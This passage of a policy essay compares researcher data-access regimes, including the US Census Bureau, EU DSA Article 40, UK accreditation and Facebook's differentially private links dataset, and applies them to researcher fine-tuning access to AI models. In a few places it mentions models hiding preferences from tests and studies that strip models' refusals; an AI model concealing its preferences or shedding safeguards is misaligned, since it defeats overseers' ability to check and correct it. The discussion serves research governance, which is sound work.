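The team would have more trouble defending its results afterwards. In the Census Bureau's sample timetable, the researchers answer referees about two years after they draft the paper. By then OpenAI would have retired GPT-4.1, and the team could not run the extra test a referee might ask for. A typical census project takes at least thirty-six months, which is also longer than the roughly thirty months between Claude 3 Haiku's release and retirement. An agreement on training access should therefore commit the developer to keeping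 the original model and the team's fine-tuned versions available until the paper has been through review.

Some questions are no longer worth answering after a wait of three to six months. In February 2024, on the day Article 40(4) was first due to apply, AlgorithmWatch asked for data on the use of chatbots before that June's European Parliament elections. The detailed rules arrived twenty months later, long after the elections. Researchers testing whether a newly released model's safeguards hold have a similar problem, because their findings are most useful in the first weeks, when the developer can still fix a flaw before many people run into it.

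Other questions are worth the wait. If a test for hidden preferences fails on last year's model, researchers have good reason to distrust it on this year's. Success is weaker evidence that the test will still work, because a newer model might hide a preference better. The team could run the same test on several generations of models to see whether it works less well on newer ones. This study would need years of access and depend on old models as much as new ones, so it would suit a long project.

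A rule like one the Census Bureau uses would make such a study easier. When the Bureau approves a project to use a dataset, it automatically adds new years of that data as they become available. An AI developer could likewise approve an experiment on one model and let it continue on the models that replace it. The developer would still want to be able to stop the work if a new model turned out to be much more dangerous.

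The Bureau is stricter about data that researchers bring in themselves, and requires a new justification and approval for anything they did not list in the proposal. The same division makes sense for training access, where researchers would bring in training examples. Running the approved tea conversations on a newer model adds little risk, but a new set of examples could teach the model something harmful.

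Studies that compare developers would need a common application. Under Article 40(4), a team that wants data from three platforms has to apply three times. The SAP has one form for all its agencies, which saves researchers some work, but each agency still makes its own decision. Reviews by several agencies took 76 days longer on average in 2025 than reviews by one. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each reviewed the tea experiment separately, the comparison could not start until the slowest review was finished.

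Approving researchers once for many projects would remove some of the delay. Special Sworn Status already works roughly this way, while Article 40(4) ties approval to a single project. In the TikTok case, three of the five failed points were about the team's status, its independence from commercial interests and its security arrangements. A standing approval could have settled most of these three points before the team chose a topic.

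But American researchers who already have clearance still wait for the agency to review each new project. To shorten that wait, a developer would have to decide in advance which experiments approved researchers can run without a separate review. Teaching a model to recommend tea could be one of them. A study of how to remove a model's refusals should still get a full review, even if it takes months.

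## Who is allowed in, and what legal duties do they take on?

Vetting checks whether the person is trustworthy, the project is legitimate, and the institution can protect the material. The Census Bureau concentrates on the person and the project, because its records stay on its own servers wherever the researcher works. Article 40(4) requires more of the institution, because a regulator can have a platform send data to a university's computers.

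### Special Sworn Status

The economist studying steel mills needs an approved project and Special Sworn Status, which puts an outsider under the same confidentiality law as the Census Bureau's employees. According to the Bureau, applicants provide fingerprints and a notarised document, take online training, and fill in a background check form covering their past addresses, jobs, education and foreign travel. A federal security agency then interviews them. The Bureau advises allowing at least three to four months.

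Foreign nationals can apply, but all applicants, including US citizens, must belong to a US institution and have lived in the country for 36 of the past 60 months. A Canadian economist who moves to Pennsylvania for a job would have to wait three years, and so would an American returning from four years in London. Once approved, researchers may never work on the project from overseas, and the Bureau suspends their status if they work abroad for three months or more.

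Researchers sign an affidavit offering the U.S. Census Bureau their services without pay and swearing not to disclose what its records contain. The Bureau's *Oath of Non-Disclosure* calls this duty "a lifetime obligation". Researchers also may not carry handwritten notes out of the room, discuss results that officials have not cleared, or open the door for a colleague who forgot a badge. They repeat their training every year, including a course on tax records, even if their project uses no tax records.

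The U.S. Census Bureau judges a project mainly by whether it benefits the Bureau. It lists 13 kinds of benefit, such as improving a survey's questions or finding errors in the Bureau's business register. Most projects must provide one. Projects that use tax information, as most studies of businesses do, must provide two from a shorter list of nine.

This is less restrictive than it sounds, because new estimates that describe the population count as a benefit, and most statistical studies produce them anyway. The steel economist could offer estimates of how mills responded to imports, then check the Bureau's register against an outside list of mill closures. The team would also have to give the Bureau at least one technical report and one working paper.

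Other rules restrict what researchers can study. The Bureau bars projects with a commercial, legal or regulatory purpose and expects proposals not to make specific policy recommendations. Researchers may not bring in data that reveals people's party affiliation, and the Bureau may turn down proposals on sensitive topics. It also considers whether a project would help maintain public trust, which lets officials reject a sound study because of how it might look.

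### What happens to researchers who break the rules

Anyone who unlawfully discloses census records faces up to five years in prison. The text of the law, in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Title 13*, sets the maximum fine at $5,000, but the Bureau's handbook says the limit is now $250,000. The Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025) says only that a general federal law on fines may override the $5,000 limit.

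A separate law, the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), protects information that agencies collect purely for statistics under a promise of confidentiality. Its own text, in Title 44 of the U.S. Code, sets the same maximum penalties of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. CIPSEA punishes only people who disclose information willfully, knowing that the law forbids it. The Title 13 offence has no such wording, and the Bureau warns researchers that its penalties can apply to mistakes. Even looking at tax records can be illegal, for example if a researcher opens a neighbour's file out of curiosity.

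Most of the Census Bureau's sanctions for researchers do not involve a court. If an economist emails a co-author a result before officials have cleared it, the Bureau treats this as a breach even if the result turns out to be harmless. The penalties increase with each offence.

| Offence | Penalty for the researcher | Who else the Bureau normally writes to |
|---|---|---|
| First | Suspension, for a period the Bureau decides | The researcher's supervisor, such as a department chair or dean |
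| Second | A one-year ban on applying for new projects, starting when the current one expires | The head of the institution, such as the university president |
| Third | Immediate suspension of sworn status and a lifetime ban on applying | The head of the institution |

If the email did reveal confidential information, the Bureau would suspend the economist's status immediately. It could impose a lifetime ban or refer the case for prosecution, even for a first offence. Two breaches within twelve months can also close the research center where they happened, so the host university and everyone else who works there have a reason to watch for carelessness.

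The procedure encourages researchers to admit breaches. They must report a suspected breach within an hour if it involves personal information and within one business day otherwise. The Bureau can choose not to write to the researcher's supervisor about a harmless, accidental breach, especially if the researcher reported it. If the researcher denies a breach that did not involve personal information, the official in charge must consult the director of a center that was not involved. The researcher can then put a rebuttal on record.

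### Separate tests in the UK

Under the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017, the UK Statistics Authority accredits the researcher, the project and the facility that holds the data, each under its own criteria. Researchers need a degree with enough mathematics or statistics, or about three years of experience in quantitative research. They also take a course on handling confidential data, pass a test and sign a declaration. Less experienced people can get provisional accreditation and work under supervision.

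British accreditation lasts five years, so a researcher who starts a second project in that time doesn't have to prove their competence again. Unlawful disclosure carries up to two years in prison, less than half the American maximum. The British system relies more on teaching people how leaks happen, which makes sense if most breaches come from carelessness.

### The seven conditions of Article 40(8)

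Even qualified researchers have no right to Special Sworn Status. Under Article 40, by contrast, the coordinator "shall grant" vetted status to researchers who show that they meet seven conditions (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). The Irish law that applies this rule, in the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), provides only that the regulator "may" grant the status, but EU regulations take precedence over national law.

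The table lists each condition and the evidence that the European Commission and the Irish regulator look for. The last column shows how Goanta and Iamnitchi fared with their request for TikTok data.

| Condition | What applicants have to show | TikTok request |
|---|---|---|
| Research affiliation | An employment contract or other legal tie to a research organisation | Failed |
| Commercial independence | For example, a signed declaration | Failed |
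| Disclosed funding | Who pays, how much, in what form and for how long | Passed |
| Security | Safeguards that suit the data, with support such as a commitment letter from the institution | Failed |
| Necessity and proportionality | Why the project needs this data for this period, and why other sources will not do | Failed |
| Systemic-risk purpose | That the research will help people understand systemic risks in the EU or assess measures against them | Passed |
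| Free publication | A commitment to publish results free of charge while protecting users' personal data | Failed |

The affiliation condition covers more than universities. According to Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, civil society organisations can qualify if they conduct scientific research mainly to support a public-interest mission. Applicants must also be independent of commercial interests, and the regulator does not treat declaring such an interest as enough to meet this condition.

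Applicants find it hard to prove that they need data they have never seen. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Data Access for Researchers under the Data Services Act* points out that applicants lack inside knowledge of what platforms collect. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but the catalogues need not be complete. American applicants have an easier task because many datasets have public documentation and a center administrator can answer questions.

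Every team member must meet every condition. A postdoc who joins after approval needs a new application, whereas the Census Bureau can add people to a running project. Vetted researchers may not show the data to journal reviewers or reuse it in another project.

Article 40 does not require an oath or set a prison term. If a researcher stops meeting the conditions, the regulator hears their side and then ends the access. Data protection law still applies, but its fines usually fall on the institution rather than the employee. An American researcher who leaks data risks prison, while a European one mainly risks losing access and exposing their university to a fine.

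### Why the TikTok request failed

Goanta and Iamnitchi's team was well prepared by academic standards. Its members, two computer scientists and a lawyer, were all familiar with research on social media. Two of them had taken part in a pilot on Article 40 hosted by the European Research Council, and they had published on the subject. The team based its security and data management plans on practices that had already won them research grants.

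The European Commission was already investigating TikTok over election risks, which supported the case that paid political content around the Romanian election was a systemic risk.

Two applicants with full-time university jobs failed to prove their affiliation because their proof was in the wrong language. Coimisiún na Meán assesses applications and supporting documents only in English or Irish.

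The other four failures were about substance. The regulator found that the team had not said enough about its commercial independence, had not shown that it could meet the security requirements, and had not justified the data and time frames it asked for. It also wanted to know what the team would publish, given the need to protect users' personal data. These points needed more detail than a grant reviewer might have required, because the regulator's approval leads to a legal demand that TikTok can challenge in court.

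Goanta and Iamnitchi's advice to treat the request as the university's own makes sense for the same reason. The request contains promises that only a university can keep, since a professor cannot personally guarantee that the university's servers are secure.

The refused applicants accept much of the blame, but they were also unlucky in their timing. On 20 February, the day after the refusal arrived, MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported the regulator's new guidance for applicants. Irish law lets the regulator require more information from applicants before it decides. Officials could use this power to ask for a translation of an employment contract, which would cost the applicant little and would not weaken any safeguard.

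### How ready researchers are

Before applications opened, the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, asked researchers whether they could meet these demands. Its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) received 116 responses between March and May 2025. Researchers passed the survey on through their own networks, so it does not represent the whole field. About 82 percent of respondents worked at academic institutions and 12 percent at non-governmental organisations.

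Most had access to the specialists an application requires. About 79 percent could consult a data protection officer or someone similar, 74 percent had legal services and 85 percent had an ethics committee. Only 39 percent had a secure processing environment, a computer system where people can analyse sensitive data without taking it away. The rest may still qualify, because a platform or another company can run the environment instead.

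Funding was the most common concern, cited as a barrier by 58 percent of respondents. Only 16 percent had full funding for the research they planned. Forty-three percent feared legal, personal or safety repercussions from studying the platforms, and better application guidance would not remove those fears.

Even so, 103 of the respondents expected to submit 602 applications in the first year, 448 of them in the first six months. Coordinators across the EU had received only 49 applications after almost seven months. The gap is so large that the requirements have probably discouraged many people from applying. Respondents probably also overestimated how much they would get done, as people often do, and it is easy to say in a survey that you will apply for data from several platforms.

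### Who is left out

Independent researchers and journalists without a research affiliation cannot get non-public data under Article 40(4). They can request public data under Article 40(12), although a reporter at a commercial newspaper might have trouble proving independence from commercial interests. In the US, the barrier for journalists is the purpose of their work. By law, researchers can use census records only to describe groups, so a reporter could not use them to investigate a single steel company.

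Small nonprofits can qualify as research organisations but may not be able to afford the lawyers and secure computers they need. Universities in poorer countries face the same problem. Article 40 sets no nationality or residence requirement, but CELE's *Data Access for Researchers*, from an Argentine center that studies freedom of expression, argues that the security requirements burden institutions in the global south most. These institutions may have to rely on a richer partner, which could then influence what they study.

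Other people worry about the lack of a geographical limit. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* points to the risk to personal data once researchers outside the EU receive it. Letting foreign researchers log into a secure environment in Europe would reduce this risk and spare them the cost of building their own. They would still see the data from abroad, so the legal rules on data transfers could apply.

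The American residence rule probably makes background checks easier, since investigators can verify a US address more easily than a foreign one. But it is a blunter way to exclude people, because it applies regardless of how sensitive the data is or how long the researcher has worked in the field. It also keeps out foreign experts who could check American findings independently.

### The case for strict vetting

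When Congress passed the current version of CIPSEA, it found that declining public trust in confidentiality makes statistics less accurate and less complete. People who expect a leak may lie or refuse to answer. A careless researcher could therefore damage surveys that thousands of others depend on, and banning that person afterwards would not repair the damage.

The Cambridge Analytica case shows why a university post is not enough to qualify a researcher for access. The academic whose app collected the Facebook data would have passed an affiliation test, but he was working with a political consultancy, so a serious check of commercial independence should have stopped him. The Irish regulator's refusal to accept disclosure alone therefore seems reasonable.

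Goanta and Iamnitchi defend strict rules even though the rules worked against their own request for data. That data could expose weaknesses in European elections, and they say that as citizens they would be disappointed if access came without safeguards. A weak approval could also hurt later applicants, because if a platform persuaded a court to overturn it, regulators would probably become more cautious about approving other requests.

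These arguments support strict checks on conflicts of interest, security and purpose more than they support rules that test how well applicants handle paperwork. A regulator that lets applicants supply a missing document can still refuse anyone who fails an important condition.

### Vetting researchers for training access

The tea experiment's team would never hold the model's weights, so its university would not need a secure facility like the one Article 40 can require. The university would still need to protect the accounts that control the training runs. Someone who stole a researcher's password could train the model to do something harmful under that researcher's name. A developer should ask who can log in, how they prove their identity and how quickly the university can shut down an account.

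The university should sign the access agreement alongside the researchers, name an official responsible for security and accept liability for agreed kinds of misuse. Small nonprofits and independent researchers could apply through a host institution that takes on these duties. The agreement should let researchers choose their own research questions, to avoid the dependence that CELE warns about.

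Developers could adopt most of the Census Bureau's noncriminal sanctions by contract, starting with a suspension and a letter to the researcher's dean. Prison sentences like those in Title 13 would need new legislation. Developers should also copy the Bureau's leniency towards people who report their own mistakes, so that a researcher who accidentally uploads the wrong training file has a good reason to call them within the hour.

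One accreditation could work for several developers if it followed the British model. An accrediting body would check the researcher's identity, training and conflicts of interest once, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would accept the result for five years. Each company would still review each project. Researchers would need a right of appeal to someone outside the companies, because otherwise one developer could get a critic banned by all three.

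The independence test would need adapting. Many AI safety researchers have received credits, fellowships or grants from developers, and free training runs are also a valuable contribution from the company under study. Excluding everyone who has received such support would leave few qualified applicants. A more practical rule would bar any AI developer's current employees, paid consultants and investors, and require everyone else to disclose past support. This rule would still be looser than the Irish regulator's approach, so published papers should name the support too.

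The biggest gap is in what the oaths cover. Census researchers promise not to reveal information, but a researcher with training access could keep that promise and still produce a dangerous model. Suppose a team fine-tunes a model on chemistry papers to study whether it becomes overconfident, and the model starts giving usable advice on nerve agents. The researchers would need to recognise the danger, stop the training and tell the developer without spreading the advice. None of the census, British or Article 40 tests checks whether they could do that.

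Vetting for projects that touch biology, chemistry or cyberattacks should include a specialist who understands the hazard, either on the research team or assigned to it. OpenAI already reviews institutions' biosafety controls before giving them its less restricted life science models. A study that teaches a model to prefer tea would not need this check, but one that removes a model's refusals would, even if the researchers never meant to ask about weapons, because the retrained model might answer anyone who did.

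## How is protected information kept from leaving with the results?

A researcher who passes every background check can still publish a table that identifies someone. Providers prevent this in two main ways. The Census Bureau lets researchers use detailed records in a controlled place and inspects whatever they want to take out. Facebook added random noise to its dataset of shared links before researchers saw it. It also kept the dataset on its own servers, so researchers worked under both kinds of protection.

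### Inside a research data center

The records at a census center are detailed, but they leave out names, addresses and Social Security numbers. Many files identify each person by a code instead, which lets researchers follow the same person across surveys. Researchers analyse the records with ordinary statistical software.

The U.S. Census Bureau also restricts which files a project can combine. Researchers may not have the public and confidential versions of the same survey together, because comparing them could reveal how the Bureau altered the public version to protect people. The Bureau doesn't allow a complete match between an outside list and its own records, because that would show who had answered a survey.

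### What officials check before results leave

Reviewers check the cell behind each number, which is the group of people or firms the number describes. The simplest rule sets a minimum cell size. Suppose a county has two steel mills and an economist wants to publish their average payroll. Each owner could double the average, subtract their own payroll and learn the other's. A minimum of three firms per cell prevents this.

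A cell with enough firms can still be unsafe if one of them is much larger than the rest. Suppose three mills ship steel worth $70 million, $25 million and $5 million, and an agency publishes the total of $100 million. The owner of the second mill can subtract its $25 million and learn that the other two shipped $75 million. The largest mill therefore shipped at most $75 million, only about 7 percent more than the true figure.

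Many agencies guard against this with a p-percent rule. They withhold a total if one firm could use it to estimate another firm's value to within p percent. In symbols, they withhold it when

T − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

where T is the total and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest values. In the example the left side is 5. With p set at 10, the right side is 7, so the agency withholds the total. If the smallest mill had shipped $10 million instead, the agency could publish. It only has to test the second-largest firm's guess about the largest, because every other guess is less precise.

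A dominance rule measures concentration instead. An agency might withhold any total in which the two largest firms account for more than 85 percent. This would also block the example above, where they account for 95 percent. But it would block a cell in which three firms account for 48, 47 and 5 percent, which a 10 percent rule would narrowly allow.

Withholding one number often isn't enough to protect it. If a table gives a state's total shipments and the figures for every county but one, readers can find the missing figure by subtraction. The agency then has to withhold a second county's figure, even if that figure would have been harmless to publish.

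Subtracting the figures in one table from those in another can also reveal one person's information. Suppose one table reports that a town's 41 steelworkers earn $50,000 on average, and another reports that the 40 who are under 65 earn $49,000. Both averages cover plenty of people, but multiplying each by its number of workers gives total earnings of $2,050,000 and $1,960,000. The difference, $90,000, is what the one worker who is 65 or older earns, and people in the town could probably identify that worker.

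Honest researchers can reveal protected information by accident. A journal referee might ask for the results without one unusual mill, and comparing the figures with and without it would reveal that mill's data. Reviewers therefore have to compare new results with those they have already released.

The Bureau reduces this problem by steering researchers away from tables. It wants most output to be results from statistical models, such as a coefficient that shows how much a rise in imports changes employment. A coefficient estimated from thousands of firms rarely reveals anything about one of them. But if a model predicts payroll using only a yes-or-no variable for each county, its coefficients amount to county averages. The Bureau suggests that researchers include such variables in the model but leave their coefficients out of the published results.

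A project also needs extra review if it releases more than 5,000 estimates from a sample, or more than one for every 30 people or firms in it. In a study of 600 mills, the extra review would begin at the twenty-first estimate, which many economists would reach in their first results table. The 5,000 limit matters only for samples of more than 150,000.

People have to make many of these judgements because a new statistical technique may reveal information in ways that no existing rule covers. The Bureau asks applicants to describe their expected output in the proposal and to list acceptable alternatives. It warns that riskier output takes longer to review and is less likely to pass.

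Limiting the number of results helps protect confidential data. In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed that, under certain conditions, someone with enough accurate statistics from a database can reconstruct most of it. The Census Bureau later tried this kind of attack on its own published tables and decided to use differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics, for the 2020 census. In *Dear Differential Privacy*, Francis (2020) considers the Bureau's attack weak because it would probably misidentify people. The Bureau still had reason to be cautious, because it cannot take back a published table if someone finds a better attack.

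### How differential privacy works

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one person, whatever else they already know. Imagine two versions of a dataset, D and D′, which are identical except that one includes Alice's record and the other doesn't. A procedure M adds random noise and publishes a result. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

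and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. In words, any result must be almost as likely without Alice as with her. Epsilon (ε) sets how close the two probabilities have to be, and a smaller epsilon requires more noise. Delta (δ) is a tiny allowance for cases in which the limit fails.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Alice's record is in the data. Ignoring delta, the published result can raise their confidence to at most 52 percent if epsilon is 0.1, 73 percent if it is 1, and 99 percent if it is 5, at which point the guarantee alone gives little protection.

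The noise hides small differences. If a provider reports exactly 1,000 shares of a link, someone who knows about 999 of them learns that there was one more. If the provider first adds a random number, typically in the dozens, the report looks much the same whether the true count is 999 or 1,000.

Each new release weakens the guarantee, because people can average several noisy answers to get closer to the true value. A provider therefore has to limit how many answers it gives. Many researchers asked Facebook (now Meta) for basic summaries of the links dataset, such as the range of each variable in each country. According to its *URL Shares FAQ*, the company could not satisfy all these requests and still guarantee privacy.

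### How Facebook protected its links dataset

Facebook originally planned to remove people's identities, group users into broad categories and publish exact counts, without adding noise. The version it released in September 2019 was much less detailed, and the next version, in early 2020, restored most of the detail. The table draws on Francis for the first two versions. The noise levels in the last column come from the dataset's codebook, as cited in *Cracking Open the European Newsfeed* (Rossi, Giglietto and Marino, 2023).

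| | Plan of July 2018 | Release of September 2019 | Release of early 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | Exact | Noise with a standard deviation of 200 | Noise with a standard deviation of 14 for shares and 2,228 for views |
| Details about users | Age, gender, region and political leaning | None | Age, gender, country and, in the US, political leaning |
| Timing of users' actions | By week | None | By month |

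The 2020 release covered 38 million links and contained more than 10 trillion numbers. For each link, it gave the number of people in each group who had viewed, clicked, shared or reacted to it. Researchers could not download the data. Facebook (2020) also kept the right to a limited review of papers, to make sure they didn't reveal confidential or user data.

Facebook designed the noise in its URLs dataset to protect single actions, such as Alice sharing one particular link. Hiding everything she did on Facebook would have required more noise if she was very active. Messing, whose team at Facebook produced the dataset, defends the choice in *Facebook Condor URLs Data Release* (2020) as a rigorous guarantee that preserves more of the signal in the data.

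The protection also covers most people's combined activity. Desfontaines's *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* gives an epsilon of 0.41 for 99 percent of users for one type of action, such as sharing, and 1.69 for 96.6 percent of users for all types together. Delta is one in 100,000 in both cases. Someone who starts out 50 percent sure that a typical user shared a link could therefore become at most about 60 percent sure from the share counts, or 84 percent sure from the whole dataset.

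### Why rare links disappear in the noise

Facebook added the same amount of noise to every count of a given type, whether the true number was three or three million. The dataset splits each link's monthly figures by three gender categories and seven age categories, so a total for France is the sum of 21 noisy numbers. Rossi and colleagues give a formula for the resulting margin of error, which for 21 numbers is

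1.96 × √21 × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This comes to about 126 for shares and 20,000 for views. The table shows what that does to four imaginary links.

| True monthly total in France | Range that contains the noisy total 95 percent of the time |
|---|---|
| 150 shares | 24 to 276 |
| 50,000 shares | 49,874 to 50,126 |
| 5,000 views | About −15,000 to 25,000 |
| 5 million views | About 4.98 million to 5.02 million |

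A researcher could measure the popular links almost perfectly but would learn very little about the other two. The negative number could occur in practice. Meta warns researchers to expect negative view counts, and links for which the number of people who shared without clicking appears to exceed the number who shared at all.

Dividing the data more finely makes totals noisier. American figures are also split into six political categories, including one for users whose leaning Facebook didn't estimate, so a link's monthly total combines 126 noisy numbers and the margin for views grows to about 49,000. Each later month included in a total adds more noise, even if nobody looks at the link any more. Meta suggests keeping only the first month or so after a link appears, when most people interact with it.

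Published studies show the same pattern. *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook, 2017-2019* (Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner, 2021) put total views of Fox News links between 22.2 and 22.3 billion. For links from livebr0adcast.com, a small site, that fact-checkers had rated false, the range was 556,000 to 2 million. A researcher could confidently report that Fox News was popular, which most people already knew, but could give only a rough estimate of how often the false stories' links were viewed.

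Researchers adapted by studying popular material. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) covers only the top 1 percent of news domains, which accounted for over 77 percent of US link views from 2017 to 2020. The signal in that data was more than 100,000 times stronger than the noise. Earlier work had found that a signal-to-noise ratio of 16 was enough to estimate the politics of a link's audience. Cody Buntain, a co-author of that earlier work, told Robinson in *Cracking the Privacy Code* (2023) that noise might overwhelm the signal in the vast majority of the dataset. The dataset is useful for studying what most people see, but much less useful for catching a small disinformation campaign early.

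### The links that never made it in

Facebook also left out links that people had publicly shared fewer than about 100 times, to avoid exposing private links such as someone's photo album. This cut-off skewed the data on what people read.

Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2021), in *Research note*, compared Facebook's dataset with the company Nielsen's records of web browsing by a panel of Americans. In December 2018, fake news made up 10 percent of clicks in Facebook's dataset but 2.5 percent of the panel's clicks from Facebook. To find out why, they searched Facebook's dataset for 1,000 links from the panel. They found 84 percent of the fake news links, 50 percent of other news links and 23 percent of links that weren't news. People tend to share fake news publicly, while many other links come from adverts that people click but don't share.

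The 84 percent figure probably rests on only about 25 fake news links. Allen and colleagues also did their work before Facebook discovered that it had left out about half of its US users, so the 10 percent figure may be off. But the match rates depend on whether a link is in the dataset, not on how many people clicked it, and an internal Facebook check found that people were more likely to share false news publicly. The cut-off therefore probably inflated the share of fake news, though perhaps not by a factor of four.

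Allen and colleagues suggest publishing only the website's name for rarely shared links. This would keep a photo album's address private while letting researchers count all the clicks to a fake news site. A fixed cut-off of 100 shares also makes countries hard to compare, because a false story reaches it more easily in India than in a small country.

### Correcting for the noise

Averaging over many links removes much of the noise from a total, but it doesn't remove the bias that noise causes in a statistical model. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many extra comments a link gets for each extra share. If noise accounts for half of the variation in the share counts, the estimated effect will be half its true size. In more complicated models, noise can exaggerate an effect or reverse its direction.

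*Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases* (Evans and King, 2022) gives a way to correct for the noise. Facebook published the size of the noise, so researchers can calculate how much it shrank the estimate and scale the estimate back up. Evans and King released free software that does this, and Facebook adapted it for Python.

The corrected estimates are right on average but have wider margins of error. King and Persily compare this to having a large sample instead of the full dataset, which social scientists are used to. The comparison is fair for studies of broad patterns, but less convincing for a researcher who wants to know how many people saw one particular story, because no correction can recover a count of 150 from a noisy report of 24.

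### Was the noise necessary?

Francis argues that Facebook's original plan already protected people well enough. It grouped users by state or region, while census tables report on much smaller areas, some with only a few thousand people. The researchers would also have worked on Facebook's systems. Francis contacted the twelve teams that had won grants to use the data. Four replied, and with the 2019 release they were essentially unable to do the research they had proposed.

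Francis had an interest in the argument as a co-founder of Aircloak, a company with a competing method. Nissim had broken an earlier version of that method, which is a good reason to be wary of claims that a dataset is safe because no one has attacked it yet. The 2020 release answered part of the criticism by restoring details about users, but Buntain's comments show that the noise remained a serious problem.

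King and Persily, the academics who ran the project, also thought the noise was unnecessary. They had expected that grouping the data by link, vetting the researchers, and monitoring and auditing every analysis would be enough. They accepted differential privacy, which they call a technological solution to a political problem, because Facebook's lawyers were willing to accept it after more than a year of discussion.

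A comparison with the Census Bureau supports them. The Bureau's OnTheMap website, which anyone can use to see where Americans live and work, has an epsilon of 8.6, according to Desfontaines. Facebook's 1.69 is much stricter, although it applied to a small group of vetted researchers on a system that Facebook controlled. The comparison is rough because the two guarantees cover different kinds of data. But a provider should be able to relax this control if several others are already strict, as the Five Safes suggest. Facebook had a strong legal reason not to relax it, since it had just paid a $5 billion fine after the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

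### Sending the code to the data

Providers can also keep researchers away from the records entirely. In remote execution, the researcher writes a program and tests it on invented data with the same columns. The provider runs the program on the real data and returns only the results. Anthropic's pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR worked much like this, but used written questions instead of a program.

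When the provider runs researchers' programs and returns only the output, researchers can't browse through people's records. The provider still has to check the output, because a program can print a record as easily as an average. Errors in the data also become harder to notice. An economist who can look at the data will quickly see that one mill reported its payroll in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, but one who receives only the average may conclude that steelworkers earn more than they do.

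### How Article 40 sets the conditions

Under Article 40(4), the regulator decides whether researchers receive the data or work in a secure environment. It has to protect the data but still allow the research. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, it can consult independent experts on this decision.

If the request for TikTok data had succeeded, for example, the regulator could have required TikTok to send the public posts to the university and keep users' reports in a secure environment. The US centers mostly use a locked room by default and make exceptions. Choosing case by case takes more work, but it avoids putting harmless data behind the strictest controls.

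Platforms may restrict which software researchers use, or tell them when to delete data, only if the regulator has made this a condition. A regulator who wants census-style output review must also make it a condition. A platform's commercial concerns are not automatically grounds for refusing access, but they can be a reason to change the method of access, for instance by moving the work to a more secure system.

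### What leaves a training project

The new weights, transcripts, evaluation scores and papers from a training project each need different treatment.

| Output | What it could give away | Who could review it | What should happen to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | The developer's model | No one, if they never leave | Stay on the developer's machines |
| Transcripts | Personal data that the model memorised, dangerous instructions, or enough answers to help train a rival model | The developer, with a specialist for hazardous subjects | Release a sample, or all of them if the topic is harmless |
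| Evaluation scores | Usually very little, though a score can point to a weak safeguard | Software, with a person to handle exceptions | Release by default |
| Papers | Trade secrets, or a recipe for removing safeguards | The developer, on a short list of agreed grounds | Publish after a brief review |

The team can also publish its training examples, which it wrote itself, without anyone's permission. A developer worried about those examples has to say so when it approves the project. Reviewers can limit some risks numerically, such as by capping the number of transcripts, but they can't use a minimum count to judge whether a chemistry answer is dangerous.

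In a secure setting for the tea experiment, the team could upload its conversations for the developer to check against the approved proposal. The developer would then run the training and label the original and retrained models A and B for the blind test. The transcripts would stay in an online workspace, where the team would run its scoring program. To take something out, the team would submit a request, and the reviewer would approve it or give a written reason for refusing.

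The weights never leave the developer, as in commercial fine-tuning, so the new parts are mainly the workspace and the review. For the tea experiment, the developer could release everything immediately. For a study of how to remove a model's refusals, it could hold back the transcripts and release only the counts, such as "the model answered 412 of 500 dangerous requests".

Remote execution could give researchers access to the model's internals as well. The team would send a program that reads the activations while the model discusses drinks, and get back a summary of how they differ between A and B. Someone might write a program that hides the weights in its results, but a limit on the size of the results would make this impractical. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte even at one byte per weight. If programs could return 10 megabytes a day, copying all the weights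 would take more than 270 years.

The review of papers needs its own limits, because a developer could use it to suppress embarrassing findings. Facebook's arrangement is a good model because it limited the review to confidential and user data. Bailey and colleagues submitted their paper on misinformation under these terms, and Facebook requested no changes. An AI developer would also need to check for hazardous details. It should have to identify any sentence it objects to and respond by a fixed date.

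Developers might prefer to protect their secrets by making results less precise, for example by rounding the model's output probabilities to the nearest 5 percent, but this can hide changes in rare behaviour. The tea experiment would still show an effect if training raised the chance of "tea" from 5 to 40 percent. A study would miss a fivefold rise in a behaviour from 0.1 to 0.5 percent of answers, because both numbers round to zero. Safety researchers often look for rare, serious behaviour, which is where Facebook's noise did the most damage. Developers should therefore give them exact numbers inside the secure setting and check any results that leave it.

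Noise is more useful when the training examples themselves contain private information. If a hospital team fine-tunes a model on messages from patients, for example, the model might memorise a message and repeat it to anyone who enters the right prompt. Developers can add noise during training to limit how much the model learns from any one patient. According to Desfontaines, Google already does this for the models that suggest the next word on its phone keyboard, with an epsilon between 0.69 and 10.61 depending on the language. The team using the tea conversations could train without noise because those conversations are made up.

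## Can an independent body stand between a company and researchers?

A developer that reviews papers about its own model has a conflict of interest. An intermediary independent of both the company and the researchers could make some of the decisions instead. Social Science One showed that an intermediary can choose researchers without the company's involvement and protect their freedom to publish. But it could not make Facebook deliver the promised data, which arrived about eighteen months late.

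### How Social Science One divided the job

King and Persily tried to break the standoff between access and freedom to publish by giving each to a different group of academics.

The first group sat on a commission of more than 80 senior academics, but only a core group of them signed confidentiality agreements with Facebook. These core members could see the company's data, policies and business plans and question its staff. In return, they agreed not to publish anything based on what they saw without the company's approval. The second group were ordinary researchers, who applied for data for a particular project and published their findings.

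The core group needed inside knowledge to choose projects well. Suppose a researcher wanted to study a feature that Facebook was secretly about to replace, or one that was the subject of a confidential lawsuit. The core group would know this and could turn the project down before the researcher spent a year on it. It could also encourage research on products that Facebook had not yet announced. But some applicants might never learn the real reason they were rejected.

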